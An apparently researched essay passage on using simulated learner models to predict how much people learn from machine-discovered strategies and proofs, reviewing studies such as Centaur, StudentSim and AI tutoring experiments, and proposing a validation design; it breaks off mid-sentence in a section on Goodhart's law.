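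The strategy was less remarkable than AlphaZero's concepts, because players without feedback already began with a final destination in 66 percent of test problems, compared with 98 percent for players with the tutor. Chess is also far too large for the exact calculation that Callaway and colleagues used. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) extends the approach to larger problems by dividing planning into levels. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends it to problems with incomplete information, and people learned more from its tutor than from practice alone or from a similar tutor without the strategy.

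### Cheap to use and still hard to learn

The formula includes the cost of using a strategy but not the difficulty of learning it. In the game with equal stakes, the best strategy follows whichever path looks most promising and has a complicated rule for when to stop looking. The tutor raised the use of a similar strategy from 0.6 percent to only 16.8 percent, although the same method had computed both strategies at the same $1 per click. The $1 charge is also a stand-in for the effort of thinking, which it doesn't measure.

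*Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) shows which parts of a strategy people fail to pick up. The 301 participants chose among five business projects and could buy up to five ratings from experts of differing reliability. The computed strategy is to ask the most reliable expert to rate a project on the most important criterion, then to ask another reliable expert about the same project if the rating is a perfect 5, and otherwise to move on to the next project.

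After ten practice problems, people with the tutor made the computed choice 43 percent of the time, against 25 percent without a tutor and 27 percent with a dummy tutor that gave random feedback. They began with a correct request in 56 percent of test problems, against 33 percent without a tutor. But even after a correct first request, they sought a further opinion on a promising project only 11 percent of the time, against 7 percent without a tutor. Heindrich and Lieder consider the whole strategy fairly easy to understand, describe and carry out. A score based on the number of steps would not have predicted which part people would miss.

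The teaching method also matters. When Callaway and colleagues removed either the waiting penalty or the highlighted answer, the spider tutor no longer had a detectable benefit, even though it taught the same strategy. A learnability score therefore applies to a strategy as taught by a particular lesson. The grandmasters' lesson was a set of AlphaZero's continuations, and an explanation might have helped them learn a concept they missed.

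To predict such results, a student agent would have to learn from the tutor's feedback the way people do. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024) presents models that discover planning strategies by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the mental steps themselves. The models explained people's behavior better than other learning mechanisms did, but even when fitted to human data, they discovered new strategies more slowly than people. A test that used them as student agents would probably reject some strategies that people can learn.

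## Which human the model should represent

Every learner model represents a particular kind of person. Maia 1100 represents a weak club player, and the saved version of AlphaZero represented a grandmaster. Choosing a different person can reverse the ranking of the artifacts. Suppose a mathematics department estimates the learning gain, in percentage points, of four pieces of AI-written material for three observers. The figures are invented. The expert with AI tools may use those tools in the tests before and after learning.

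| Material | Novice | Expert | Expert with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick for dividing by 9 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Guide to checking answers by estimation | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-page proof with a new idea | 0 | 35 | 25 |
| Hundred-page proof | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The novice gains the most from the trick and nothing from the long proof, while the expert with AI tools gains the most from the long proof and nothing from the trick. An expert with the tools gains less from the short proof than an expert without them, because the tools can already solve some of the test problems without the proof.

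### What a description of the observer has to include

Calling the observer an expert specifies only their prior knowledge. A person who knows more can follow more but finds less of it new. Hughes and colleagues give the extreme example of an oracle who knows the perfect strategy in Go. If the oracle judges AlphaZero by its win rate against that strategy, no version of AlphaZero will ever be novel to the oracle.

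How much time the human has also matters. Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon, τ, and consider only artifacts that appear before it. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. A person watching AdA train would keep seeing new abilities for about a month, after which the novelty levels off. The horizon can also change which of two lessons is better. If one lesson adds 20 points in the first hour and then nothing, and another adds one point an hour, the first is better for someone with ten hours and the second for someone with thirty.

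People forget some of what they study, like a reader who has forgotten derivatives by the time the chain rule comes up. An AI system with a larger memory could keep learning from a series of artifacts long after people could no longer follow, which is one of Hughes and colleagues' reasons for treating humans as the observers who matter most for safety. A learner model that never forgets will also overestimate how long people can keep learning, so its description should include the delay between the lesson and the test.

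The description should also list the tools the person can use. These must be the same before and after the lesson and in the control group, because otherwise the score could reflect a difference in tools rather than what the person learned.

Finally, beating the machine is a poor criterion for successful learning. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Improving by 100 points would raise that to about one in 900, a difference too small to detect in a reasonable number of games, so almost every strategy would look impossible to learn.

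### Novices and experts

Most people are novices in most subjects, and data on novices are plentiful, which are both reasons to model one. The original Maia chess networks had 12 million games for each rating band. However, a novice lacks the background for many advanced ideas, so the model will reject them. For example, a chess player rated 1100 learns nothing from a pawn sacrifice whose benefit appears twenty moves later.

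That objection is weaker than it looks, because a discovery can be hard to make but easy to learn. Hughes and colleagues mention a search for weaknesses in Go programs that found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, which beat reimplementations of AlphaZero. The people in Brinkmann and colleagues' network task were also novices. A novice model can keep discoveries of this kind, which people missed because they were looking elsewhere. It loses those that require years of training, although some of them might pass if the researcher scored a whole sequence of lessons, including the prerequisites.

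An expert already has the prerequisites, and the four grandmasters' improvement on AlphaZero's puzzles suggests that experts can learn from machine-made artifacts. Experts also know what their field knows, so a good model of an expert would also filter out ideas that aren't new to the field.

Few experts are available to build such a model from, though. The Go database used in *Opening strategies* has 31,559 games by 1,852 human players from 2016 to 2024, or about 34 games per player. The whole database is very small for training a model from scratch, since the chess model Maia-2 was trained on 169 million games. But 34 games might be enough to adjust an existing model to one professional, because Maia4All could adapt a chess network to a person with about 20.

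Experts of equal strength also learn at different speeds. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones once strong AI programs became available. A model that receives only a rating would treat younger and older players of equal strength alike. Expertise can also hinder learning. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which even experts failed to adopt a better but unfamiliar option when they knew a familiar one worked.

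### People who work with AI tools

Many people who encounter a machine's discovery will have another machine to explain it. They can follow more than an unaided person, but may retain little of it. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which describes the experiment with GPT-4 tutors mentioned at the start, conducted with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

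In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to practice with books and notes only, with an ordinary chat interface called GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. The instructions for GPT Tutor included the correct solution, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer. The table shows average scores calculated from the estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

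| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its effect on exam scores was close to zero (between about −3 and +2 points), so the guardrails removed the harm but did not produce a measurable benefit. Both tutors would have looked very successful if they had been scored only on assisted work.

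Bastani and colleagues think the main trouble with GPT Base was that students used it as a crutch. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51 percent of the time, but the data mostly don't support the idea that it taught students mistakes. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, practice scores fell sharply, but there was no clear additional loss on the matching exam problems. The students didn't notice the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

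A newer experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), is a little more encouraging. It found that AI help during mathematics practice made students more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a delayed test, the most promising gains came when the software combined AI help with a requirement to answer three questions correctly in a row, but these gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material the students had practiced.

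School students who want to finish an exercise are not much like researchers who want to understand a result. In October 2026, several mathematicians absorbed an AI proof within weeks. The proof, which OpenAI published on October 2, showed that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 operations. The best exponent known in 2024 was about 2.371, and OpenAI had already reported one below 2.258 in late September. The October proof was non-constructive, meaning it showed that a fast method exists without giving one. On October 27, Shpilka (2026) explained the proof and supplied a method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026) gave a self-contained, constructive proof in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

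Besides checking the steps, Pass isolated one construction from OpenAI's paper, generalized it into a way of replacing many polynomial multiplications with fewer, and showed how to chain these replacements. Using an idea in a new argument is close to what a test with new items is meant to measure. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists further results by outsiders, including one by Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showing that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4.

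The case is incomplete evidence about learnability. Mathematicians who tried to understand the proof and gave up did not publish papers about it, and a finished paper doesn't show how much its author understands and how much a tool may have contributed. The case does show how much the time horizon matters. A model of a specialist with one afternoon would probably have given the October proof a score near zero, while a model of the same specialist with a month would have given it a high one. A computer can also confirm a theorem well before any person has learned from its proof. On November 24, OpenAI followed with a 111-page proof that no method can do better than 9/4, and formalized the exponent in the proof-checking language Lean. Six days later, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist.

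### One person learns and passes it on

Shpilka's exposition is itself an artifact, and probably easier to learn from than the original. Most people who come to understand the faster method will do so through papers like it. A learner model of the average mathematician reading OpenAI's preprint would leave this out, because the relevant observer here is a population in which a few people learn from the machine and the rest learn from them.

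Brinkmann and colleagues built their experiment around this process. They ran 30 chains, each a small population. Fifteen of the chains had machines in the first generation, and every later generation in all 30 had eight people. Each newcomer saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, and tried each network on their own. Newcomers knew that some players might be machines, but not which.

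About 87 percent of people chose to learn from the highest scorer on offer, and 90 percent of those who could choose a machine's demonstrations did so. By the last generation, everyone in these populations had learned from a chain of players that led back to a machine. Four generations after the machines, the remaining advantage was about 229 points. Its 95 percent interval is wide, from 72 to 407, because people in the same population influence one another.

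In each generation, only about 30 to 50 percent of the people in the populations with machines described the strategy when asked to write down how they played. Others may have used it without saying so. Still, a population can keep a strategy that many of its members never grasp. Suppose each newcomer learns it with probability t, as long as at least one person in the previous generation knows it. With n people per generation, the chance that it survives g generations is

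[1 − (1 − t)ⁿ]^g.

With eight people per generation and four generations, the strategy survives 79 percent of the time if t is 0.3, but only 11 percent if t is 0.1. With 80 people per generation, survival is almost certain even if t is 0.1. A strategy that nine in ten people fail to learn can therefore still be learnable for a large community.

The formula assumes that newcomers can find the person who knows the better strategy. In the experiment they could, because they saw everyone's score. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated populations of 20 agents over 20 generations. The better strategy neither spread nor lasted when scores were very noisy or learners paid little attention to them. People can count the results of a new chess opening, but they may need years to see the benefit of a new way to organize a proof.

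Professional Go is the best natural example. Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to estimate how many percentage points lower the player's chance of winning was than after KataGo's own choice, and subtracted that difference from 100. A move 3 points worse than KataGo's scored 97. Average move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

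After 2016, players also made novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first one that makes its sequence of moves different from any in the earlier records. Before the machines arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterward they were only 0.09 points worse, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

To test whether the players had simply memorized the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved. Memorization also can't easily explain why quality rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached an unprecedented position, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

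A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it can't rule out other changes in 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin and colleagues that comes closer to having a control group. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

For 66 years, professionals studied each other's games with little effect on the average quality of their moves. A model fitted to data from those years would have predicted that they had almost nothing left to learn. How fast people improve depends on the material they learn from, so an estimate based on old material may not apply to a machine's discoveries.

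### Combining several observers

If an artifact is meant for more than one kind of person, someone has to turn several scores into one. The robot planner of Yammanuru and colleagues used a weighted sum, with negative weights for hostile observers. Applied to the department's four pieces of material, the simplest rules give these results:

| Material | Average | Worst case | At least one observer |
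|---|---|---|---|
| Trick for dividing by 9 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Guide to estimation | 5.7 | 4 | 8 |
| Two-page proof | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Hundred-page proof | 18.3 | 0 | 50 |

Each rule gives a different winner. The two-page proof wins on the average, but the average doesn't show who gains, and the result depends on the weights. If 90 percent of the audience are novices, 9 percent experts and 1 percent experts with tools, the trick scores about 40 and the two-page proof about 3. Averaging also counts ten points on a novice's test as equal to ten on an expert's.

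The worst-case rule takes the lowest of the three scores. It suits material that everyone has to understand, such as safety instructions. Here it selects the guide, which helps everyone a little but no one much. The rule's flaw is that it treats material an observer already knows the same as material an observer can't follow. The trick and the proofs both score zero, the trick because experts already know it and the proofs because novices can't follow them. Leaving out observers who have nothing left to learn would help.

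Taking the highest score suits a search for discoveries, where one person who understands is enough to start with. However, it ignores everyone else, including whether that person can explain the idea to them. It is also the rule most sensitive to noise. The highest score is partly luck, as with the top-ranked game levels, so the observer who produced it needs a second test on new data.

None of these rules includes teaching. For the hundred-page proof, the department may want to know whether the expert who gained 50 points could write the ten pages from which the other experts would gain 30. The table doesn't show this, and predicting it would require a model that represents a teacher as well as a learner.

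### Why a frozen model goes out of date

Any person the model represents keeps learning after researchers stop training the model. When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the same move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Human players' moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, when a similar program became public. A predictor last trained in 2016 would still classify many of those moves as beyond human play, and would recommend teaching professionals what they already know.

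The opposite error, using an outdated model, is harder to notice. Suppose the two-page proof becomes a standard part of graduate courses. Its learning gain for an expert falls from 35 to zero, while the hundred-page proof's gain might rise from 5 to 20 because it uses the same idea. A frozen model would still produce the old scores, so the short proof would still be recommended and the long one rejected. Teaching any artifact changes the scores of those that depend on it, so a list of a thousand strategies needs to be re-ranked after people have learned the first dozen.

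Retraining once a year may not be often enough. In Choi and colleagues' study, the quality of Go moves was stable until early 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and leveled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. A model trained in 2015 was still good in 2016 but badly out of date by 2018. Retraining when a new program is released makes more sense than retraining on a fixed schedule.

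KataGo's imitation network takes the date of the game as an input, which helps with past games but gives it no data on what players will learn next year. Players in the same year also differ in what they know. The Korean players in military service, for example, had not learned the same things as their peers. Populations can also lose knowledge. In six of Brinkmann and colleagues' 15 populations with machines, the winning strategy had disappeared by the end, so it would have been new to the next generation.

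Models of people with AI tools probably go out of date fastest, because the tools change faster than the people. In 2023, Bastani and colleagues' students practiced with a chat program that got about half of the problems wrong. Students today would have a much better one, so the experiment's practice scores no longer describe students with current tools. The exam scores may have held up better, since a student can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

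A researcher who replaces the model every few months can't compare scores over time, because a strategy's score may fall when only the model has changed. Keeping the old versions solves this. The researcher can use the newest version to decide what to teach next, and run the same strategies through every version to estimate what people have learned between versions.

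## How to tell whether a stand-in learner is good enough

Even after researchers decide which person to model, the model may not behave like that person. A systematic review of work on simulated learners in education from 2010 to 2019 found that almost half of the studies gave no evidence that their models were valid.

The reviewers proposed a common standard based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For learners, a judge could try to tell the records of simulated students from those of real ones. How much this proves depends on what the records contain. Judges could hardly tell the simulated programmer BEAGLE from real students, but they saw only its work. If the records also included a lesson and a test a week later, judges might notice when a simulated student learns too easily.

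### Six tests, from the next answer to new material

Someone choosing a dozen strategies from a thousand needs a model that predicts which ones people will learn most from. Most evaluations use easier tests, and a model can pass one of these and fail another.

| Test | A model that passes | Why it fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the next answer | Small knowledge tracing networks, which predicted right and wrong answers with about 73 percent accuracy | They output only the chance of a correct answer, not which mistake a student will make |
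| Matches the spread and kinds of errors | Maia-2, which gives realistic probabilities to club players' mistakes | Its weights are fixed, so its learning curve is flat |
| Matches learning curves | Bayesian knowledge tracing, fitted to practice records | Its learning probability stays the same if someone rewrites the lesson |
| Responds to instruction as people do | The Apprentice Learner without forgetting, which improved after both worked examples and practice | It ranked two lessons on facts in the wrong order |
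| Ranks artifacts by learning gain as people do | The Apprentice Learner, which picked the better lesson in two experiments | It can't study a chess strategy until someone lists the features that matter |
| Does so on artifacts unlike the training data | None so far | – |

The passes in the lower half of the table are generous. Nobody compared the Apprentice Learner's reactions to particular hints with people's, and the ranking test consisted of only two choices, each between two lessons.

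The tests also don't form a strict sequence. The Apprentice Learner requested help far more often than students did, so it failed to match their errors, but it still predicted which lessons would work. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, point out that a simulator good enough for ranking difficulty may be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by asking questions. They use the term interventional fidelity for how realistically a simulated learner changes after different tutor actions, and want researchers to report what they validated and for which use.

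Comparing a simulated learner with students' learning curves can be an easier test than it sounds. When Koedinger and colleagues did this with SimStudent's skill lists, SimStudent predicted only which problems require different skills. A statistical model fitted to the students' answers then determined which ones were harder. Koedinger and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a simulated class works through the tutoring software and researchers compare its records with those of a real class.

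Tests of error types have become more detailed. In *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check whether a simulated learner attempts a problem, how the solution unfolds, what the final answer is and how well it scores. With 52,566 mathematics and physics records from 2,000 learners, their system did best on five of six measures. However, it updates its description of each learner as that learner's real answers arrive, so it can follow a person's learning without being able to predict what a new lesson would teach them.

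### Matching a player's moves or a player's habits

Move-matching accuracy, the usual score for chess models, can give the less humanlike model a higher score, even as a test of the next answer. Suppose a player chooses among three moves 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. A model that always picks the most common move matches the player 50 percent of the time. A model that varies its choices in the same proportions as the player is more humanlike, but it matches only 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04).

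Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, raise this objection and propose comparing distributions of moves instead. If P is the player's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, then the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

Schut and colleagues also used KL to train their student agent. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the model that always picks the same move scores 0.31 and the one that varies its choices scores 0.

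The researchers adapted Maia-2 to each of 16 chess champions and then added a limited tree search. Positions rarely repeat, so they plotted each move as a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the player's and the model's moves fell into each cell.

| Compared with the champion's games | Moves matched | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
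| Maia-2 adapted to the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| Other games by the same champion | – | 0.046 |

Adding search makes the model much less accurate but gives it the lowest average divergence from its champion, 0.101. The two most similar champions the researchers compared also have a divergence of 0.101 from each other.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of search. The two versions without search always played their most probable move, like the first model in the example, so their play was less varied than their probabilities imply. Drawing moves at random according to those probabilities might reduce the divergence without any search. Sogliuzzo and colleagues themselves warn that search may simply smooth the distribution. Another weakness of the map is that a model could have the right overall mix of moves and still choose the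 wrong one in most positions.

The objection to accuracy is sound, but it doesn't apply to perplexity, because a model gets a better perplexity by spreading its probability over several options where people's choices vary. In the three-move example, the varied model has a perplexity of about 2.8, while the model that puts all its probability on one move has an infinite perplexity as soon as the player chooses another.

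### Centaur and changed instructions

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at a general stand-in for people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of psychology experiments and presented it as a foundation model of human cognition. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed the best specialized model for each task.

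Centaur also does well at matching the spread of behavior across people, at least in one experiment called the two-step task. A person first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to a particular second choice, which may give a reward, but occasionally it leads to the other one. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a simple learner repeats the first pick because it was rewarded, while a planner switches because the other option leads to that second choice more often. Some people mostly act like the simple learner, some mostly like the planner, and others mix the two.

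*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur produces similar shares of all three groups when it plays the task by itself. When it predicts real people's choices, its average loss is 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60 for the choice the person made. The paper also points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planner's kind of calculation, so it may produce the same mix of behavior differently.

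If a stand-in learner produces behavior differently from people, the difference matters when conditions change. In the preprint *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) systematically altered the instructions to test whether Centaur's success comes from understanding the task or from superficial statistical cues. They identify understanding instructions as its fundamental limitation. Suppose an experiment normally tells people to win as many points as they can. If the instructions now say to press the left button every time, people's choices change completely. A model that still predicts the usual pattern is relying on regularities in earlier choices. Such a model could predict existing experiments very well and still be useless for scoring lessons, because a lesson works by changing what people do.

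The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, writes that Centaur recalled more digits and responded faster than people can. A stand-in with that memory would overestimate how much of a long explanation a person can retain.

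Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and *Not Even Wrong* notes that they toned this down when the work was published in 2025. The weaker claim partly answers the objection that Centaur doesn't explain the mind, but not the objection from the altered instructions, because those test prediction, which Centaur is supposed to be good at.

### StudentSim's two measures

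*StudentSim*, a paper from September 2026, directly tests how simulated students respond to instruction. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a separate simulator for each of 60 real students: 30 chess players on Lichess, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 school students learning mathematics. They scored each simulator on behavioral fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the student's, and guidance responsiveness, which is how readily it changes a wrong answer in the direction a tutor's guidance points.

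Each simulator is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained in two stages. The first stage uses records from many people, such as 100,000 records from 100 chess players. The second uses only the individual's own records, about 1,000 in chess, 153 in mathematics and 73 in English. One in five records in the training mix includes a tutor's guidance and a corrected answer. When the researchers replaced the pooled chess records with one player's records repeated 100 times, fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.46, so other people's games help predict an individual. All the test records are later than the training records.

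Fidelity has a different definition in each subject. In chess, it is move-matching accuracy. In mathematics, the simulator chooses among four answers, one from the student and three that other students often gave, and scores a point for picking the student's own. In English, the simulator writes an essay, and a grammar checker counts the errors in it and in the student's real essay. If the two have a and b errors per 100 words, their similarity is

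1 − |a − b| / max(a, b).

Eight errors compared with ten gives 0.8. Half of the score comes from the total error rate and half from the average similarity across seven error types.

| | Fidelity: chess | Fidelity: English | Fidelity: math | Responsiveness: chess | Responsiveness: English | Responsiveness: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
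| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Maia-2 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.27 | – | – |
| Same small model, untrained | – | 0.51 | 0.49 | – | 0.02 | 0.61 |

StudentSim has the highest score in every column, but some of its leads are less meaningful than they look. In chess, it received Maia-2's five most likely moves with their probabilities, and GPT-5.4 did not. Its chess result is better read as a gain of about 6 points over Maia-2's predictions, from personal records and further training.

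The mathematics score has a more serious flaw. Students answered correctly in 70.6 percent of the test records, so a program that solved every problem would score 0.71, well above StudentSim's 0.64, while making none of the students' mistakes. A separate score for the problems that students got wrong would show whether StudentSim predicts their errors.

### A simulated student who always takes the hint

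Guidance responsiveness is the share of cases in which the simulator, after reading the guidance, gives the answer the guidance points to. It does not take into account what the real student did next. For chess and mathematics, the researchers had no data on how students responded to guidance, because language models wrote it afterward for mistakes people had made without a tutor. For English, they used teachers' corrections, and the target is the correction, not the learner's next attempt.

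Suppose that real students correct 60 percent of their mistakes after a certain kind of hint. A perfect simulator would score 0.60. A simulator that scored 0.91 would rank above it, although it overestimates the hint's effect by 31 percentage points. A measure of realism should instead reward a small gap,

|share corrected by the simulator − share corrected by the real students|,

for each kind of hint. Since every training example with guidance ends in the right answer, StudentSim has had no opportunity to learn how students misunderstand a hint or ignore it.

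When a chess tutor named the correct move and explained it, StudentSim switched to that move 99.6 percent of the time, which it could do by copying. When the tutor only asked leading questions, StudentSim switched to the correct move 76 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.4. Finding the move from questions requires some reasoning about the position. StudentSim's two figures don't measure how often the player would have found the move.

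Responsiveness is also easy to train. In one chess experiment, a model trained without guidance examples scored 0.17 on responsiveness. When guidance made up 2.5 percent of the training records, the model learned to follow advice and its score rose to 0.83, but its fidelity in predicting the players' own moves stayed at 0.49.

A control would make the score more informative. Maia-2 can't process guidance, yet it scored 0.27 because it predicted the best move in about a quarter of the positions where the player had missed it. Sending hints meant for a different mistake, as Do and colleagues did, would separate the effect of a hint's content from the effect of being told to try again.

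Before anyone relies on the mathematics figure, someone needs to explain why the same trained model scored 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in another on a subset of 315 records. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can flip close decisions, and say that the score on all 879 records is stable. But independent flips would seldom move an average over 315 records by more than a few hundredths, so the cause was probably more systematic.

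The researchers defend their choice of target by noting that educators also score assisted work against the right answer. They also use StudentSim to train a chess tutor, which requires checking whether the tutor's guidance had the intended effect. Responsiveness is therefore a reasonable check that a simulator can process a lesson at all. But it measures a second attempt at the same problem, and the simulator's weights don't change between problems, so it can't show whether anything carries over to a new one.

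### Simulated classes beside real ones

Few studies have yet compared simulated learners with real ones, and those that have tend to find differences. Adak and colleagues cite studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in the errors they made, what they contributed to a conversation and how they learned. They also cite studies in which teachers found the simulated students unrealistically attentive.

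Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, tested a tutoring system with both simulated learners and real students. LEA has a Chat mode that answers questions, a Tutor mode that asks them and a Quiz mode. The researchers first ran 14,143 interactions with six types of simulated learner, then offered LEA to 41 students in a master's course on machine learning. Eight of those students answered a survey.

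| Mode | With simulated learners | With eight students |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answer quality 0.88, above target | All 8 found the answers accurate and relevant |
| Tutor | Suitable adaptation 0.81, just above the target of 0.80 | 3 agreed that it adapted well when they were unsure |
| Quiz | Match with course content 0.75, below the target of 0.80 | All 8 found the questions well matched |

The simulation's predictions were right for Chat, too high for Tutor and too low for Quiz. The simulation also failed to reveal a fault, reported by two students, that made the quiz repeat questions. One student got so stuck in Tutor mode that they pasted LEA's text back as an answer to move the conversation along. The simulated learners followed preset rules, and their mental states came from the same family of formulas LEA uses to estimate a learner's state, so they were unlikely to expose errors in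 those formulas. The more detailed results did give some warning about Tutor mode, which had scored worse with learners who knew little.

A survey of eight volunteers is weak evidence. Five had used LEA only once or twice, and three agreed with both some statements and their opposites. The simulation scores and survey answers use different scales, and neither measures learning.

In *VizQStudio* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), instructors used simulated students to refine multiple-choice questions about reading charts. In tests with real people, the questions supported learning about as well as established ones did, so the simulated students evidently didn't badly mislead the instructors. To find out whether the simulated students helped, the researchers would also need to test questions that the same instructors had refined without them.

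### A minimal validation study

None of these comparisons checks whether a model ranks many artifacts as people would. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Ten measured human learning and only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material, although many of the others had different aims. Koedinger and colleagues recommend a follow-up experiment for their own examples of choosing between lessons, but acknowledge that nobody had run it.

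A small study of this kind could test 30 short lessons, each on a different strategy, with 300 people. The researchers would record the model's predicted learning gain for every lesson before collecting any data. They would pick lessons from the whole range of predictions, not only the highest.

Each person takes a pretest on ten of the strategies, studies five of those ten, chosen at random, and returns a week later for a test with new problems on all ten. Each strategy then has 50 people who studied it and 50 who studied others instead, and its learning gain is how much more the first group improved than the second. The strategies have to be distinct enough that a lesson on one doesn't help with another.

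The main result is the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of lessons and d is the difference between a lesson's two ranks. If the model ranks five lessons 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and people's gains rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Five lessons are far too few, however. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for a measured correlation of 0.6.

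| Lessons | Plausible range for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.09 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

A study with ten lessons can't tell whether the model is worthless or excellent, but one with 30 can at least rule out a worthless model. Recruiting more people for the same ten lessons would not help, because the study is meant to measure how well the model ranks lessons in general.

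Testing fewer people makes the measured gains noisier, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect model can be expected to reach. If each test has four problems per strategy and success rates are near one half, luck alone gives a person's improvement a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 50 then has a standard error of about 7 points. If the lessons' true gains vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, about two thirds of the variance in the measured gains comes from true differences between lessons. A perfect model's expected correlation with the measured gains is then only about √(2/3), or 0.82. Researchers can estimate this limit by splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the gains from each half.

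Researchers should also run the same comparison with a plain difficulty estimate and with experienced teachers' guesses, since a complicated simulator that does no better than these isn't worth using. For someone who will teach only a few lessons, the most useful figure is how much more people gain, on average, from the six lessons the model ranks highest than from all 30. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the gains vary as assumed, that difference should be nine or ten points.

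Testing the model on unfamiliar material takes a second set of lessons. Researchers who tuned the model on chess openings could test it on endgames, or on strategies from another game. Setting aside half of the original 30 lessons instead would leave only 15, and a measured correlation of 0.6 could then reflect a true value anywhere from 0.09 to 0.86.

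## What happens when artifacts are optimized against the learner model

A validation study measures how accurately a learner model scores typical artifacts. But someone searching for the best artifacts picks those with the highest scores, and the model tends to overrate these. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Why the top score is too high

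Suppose the true learning gains of a thousand strategies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors follow the same curve, independently of the gains, and each score is the true gain plus the error. The scores then correlate with the gains at 0.71, which would look respectable in a validation study.

The highest of the thousand scores is about 4.6 on average. For a strategy with a given score,

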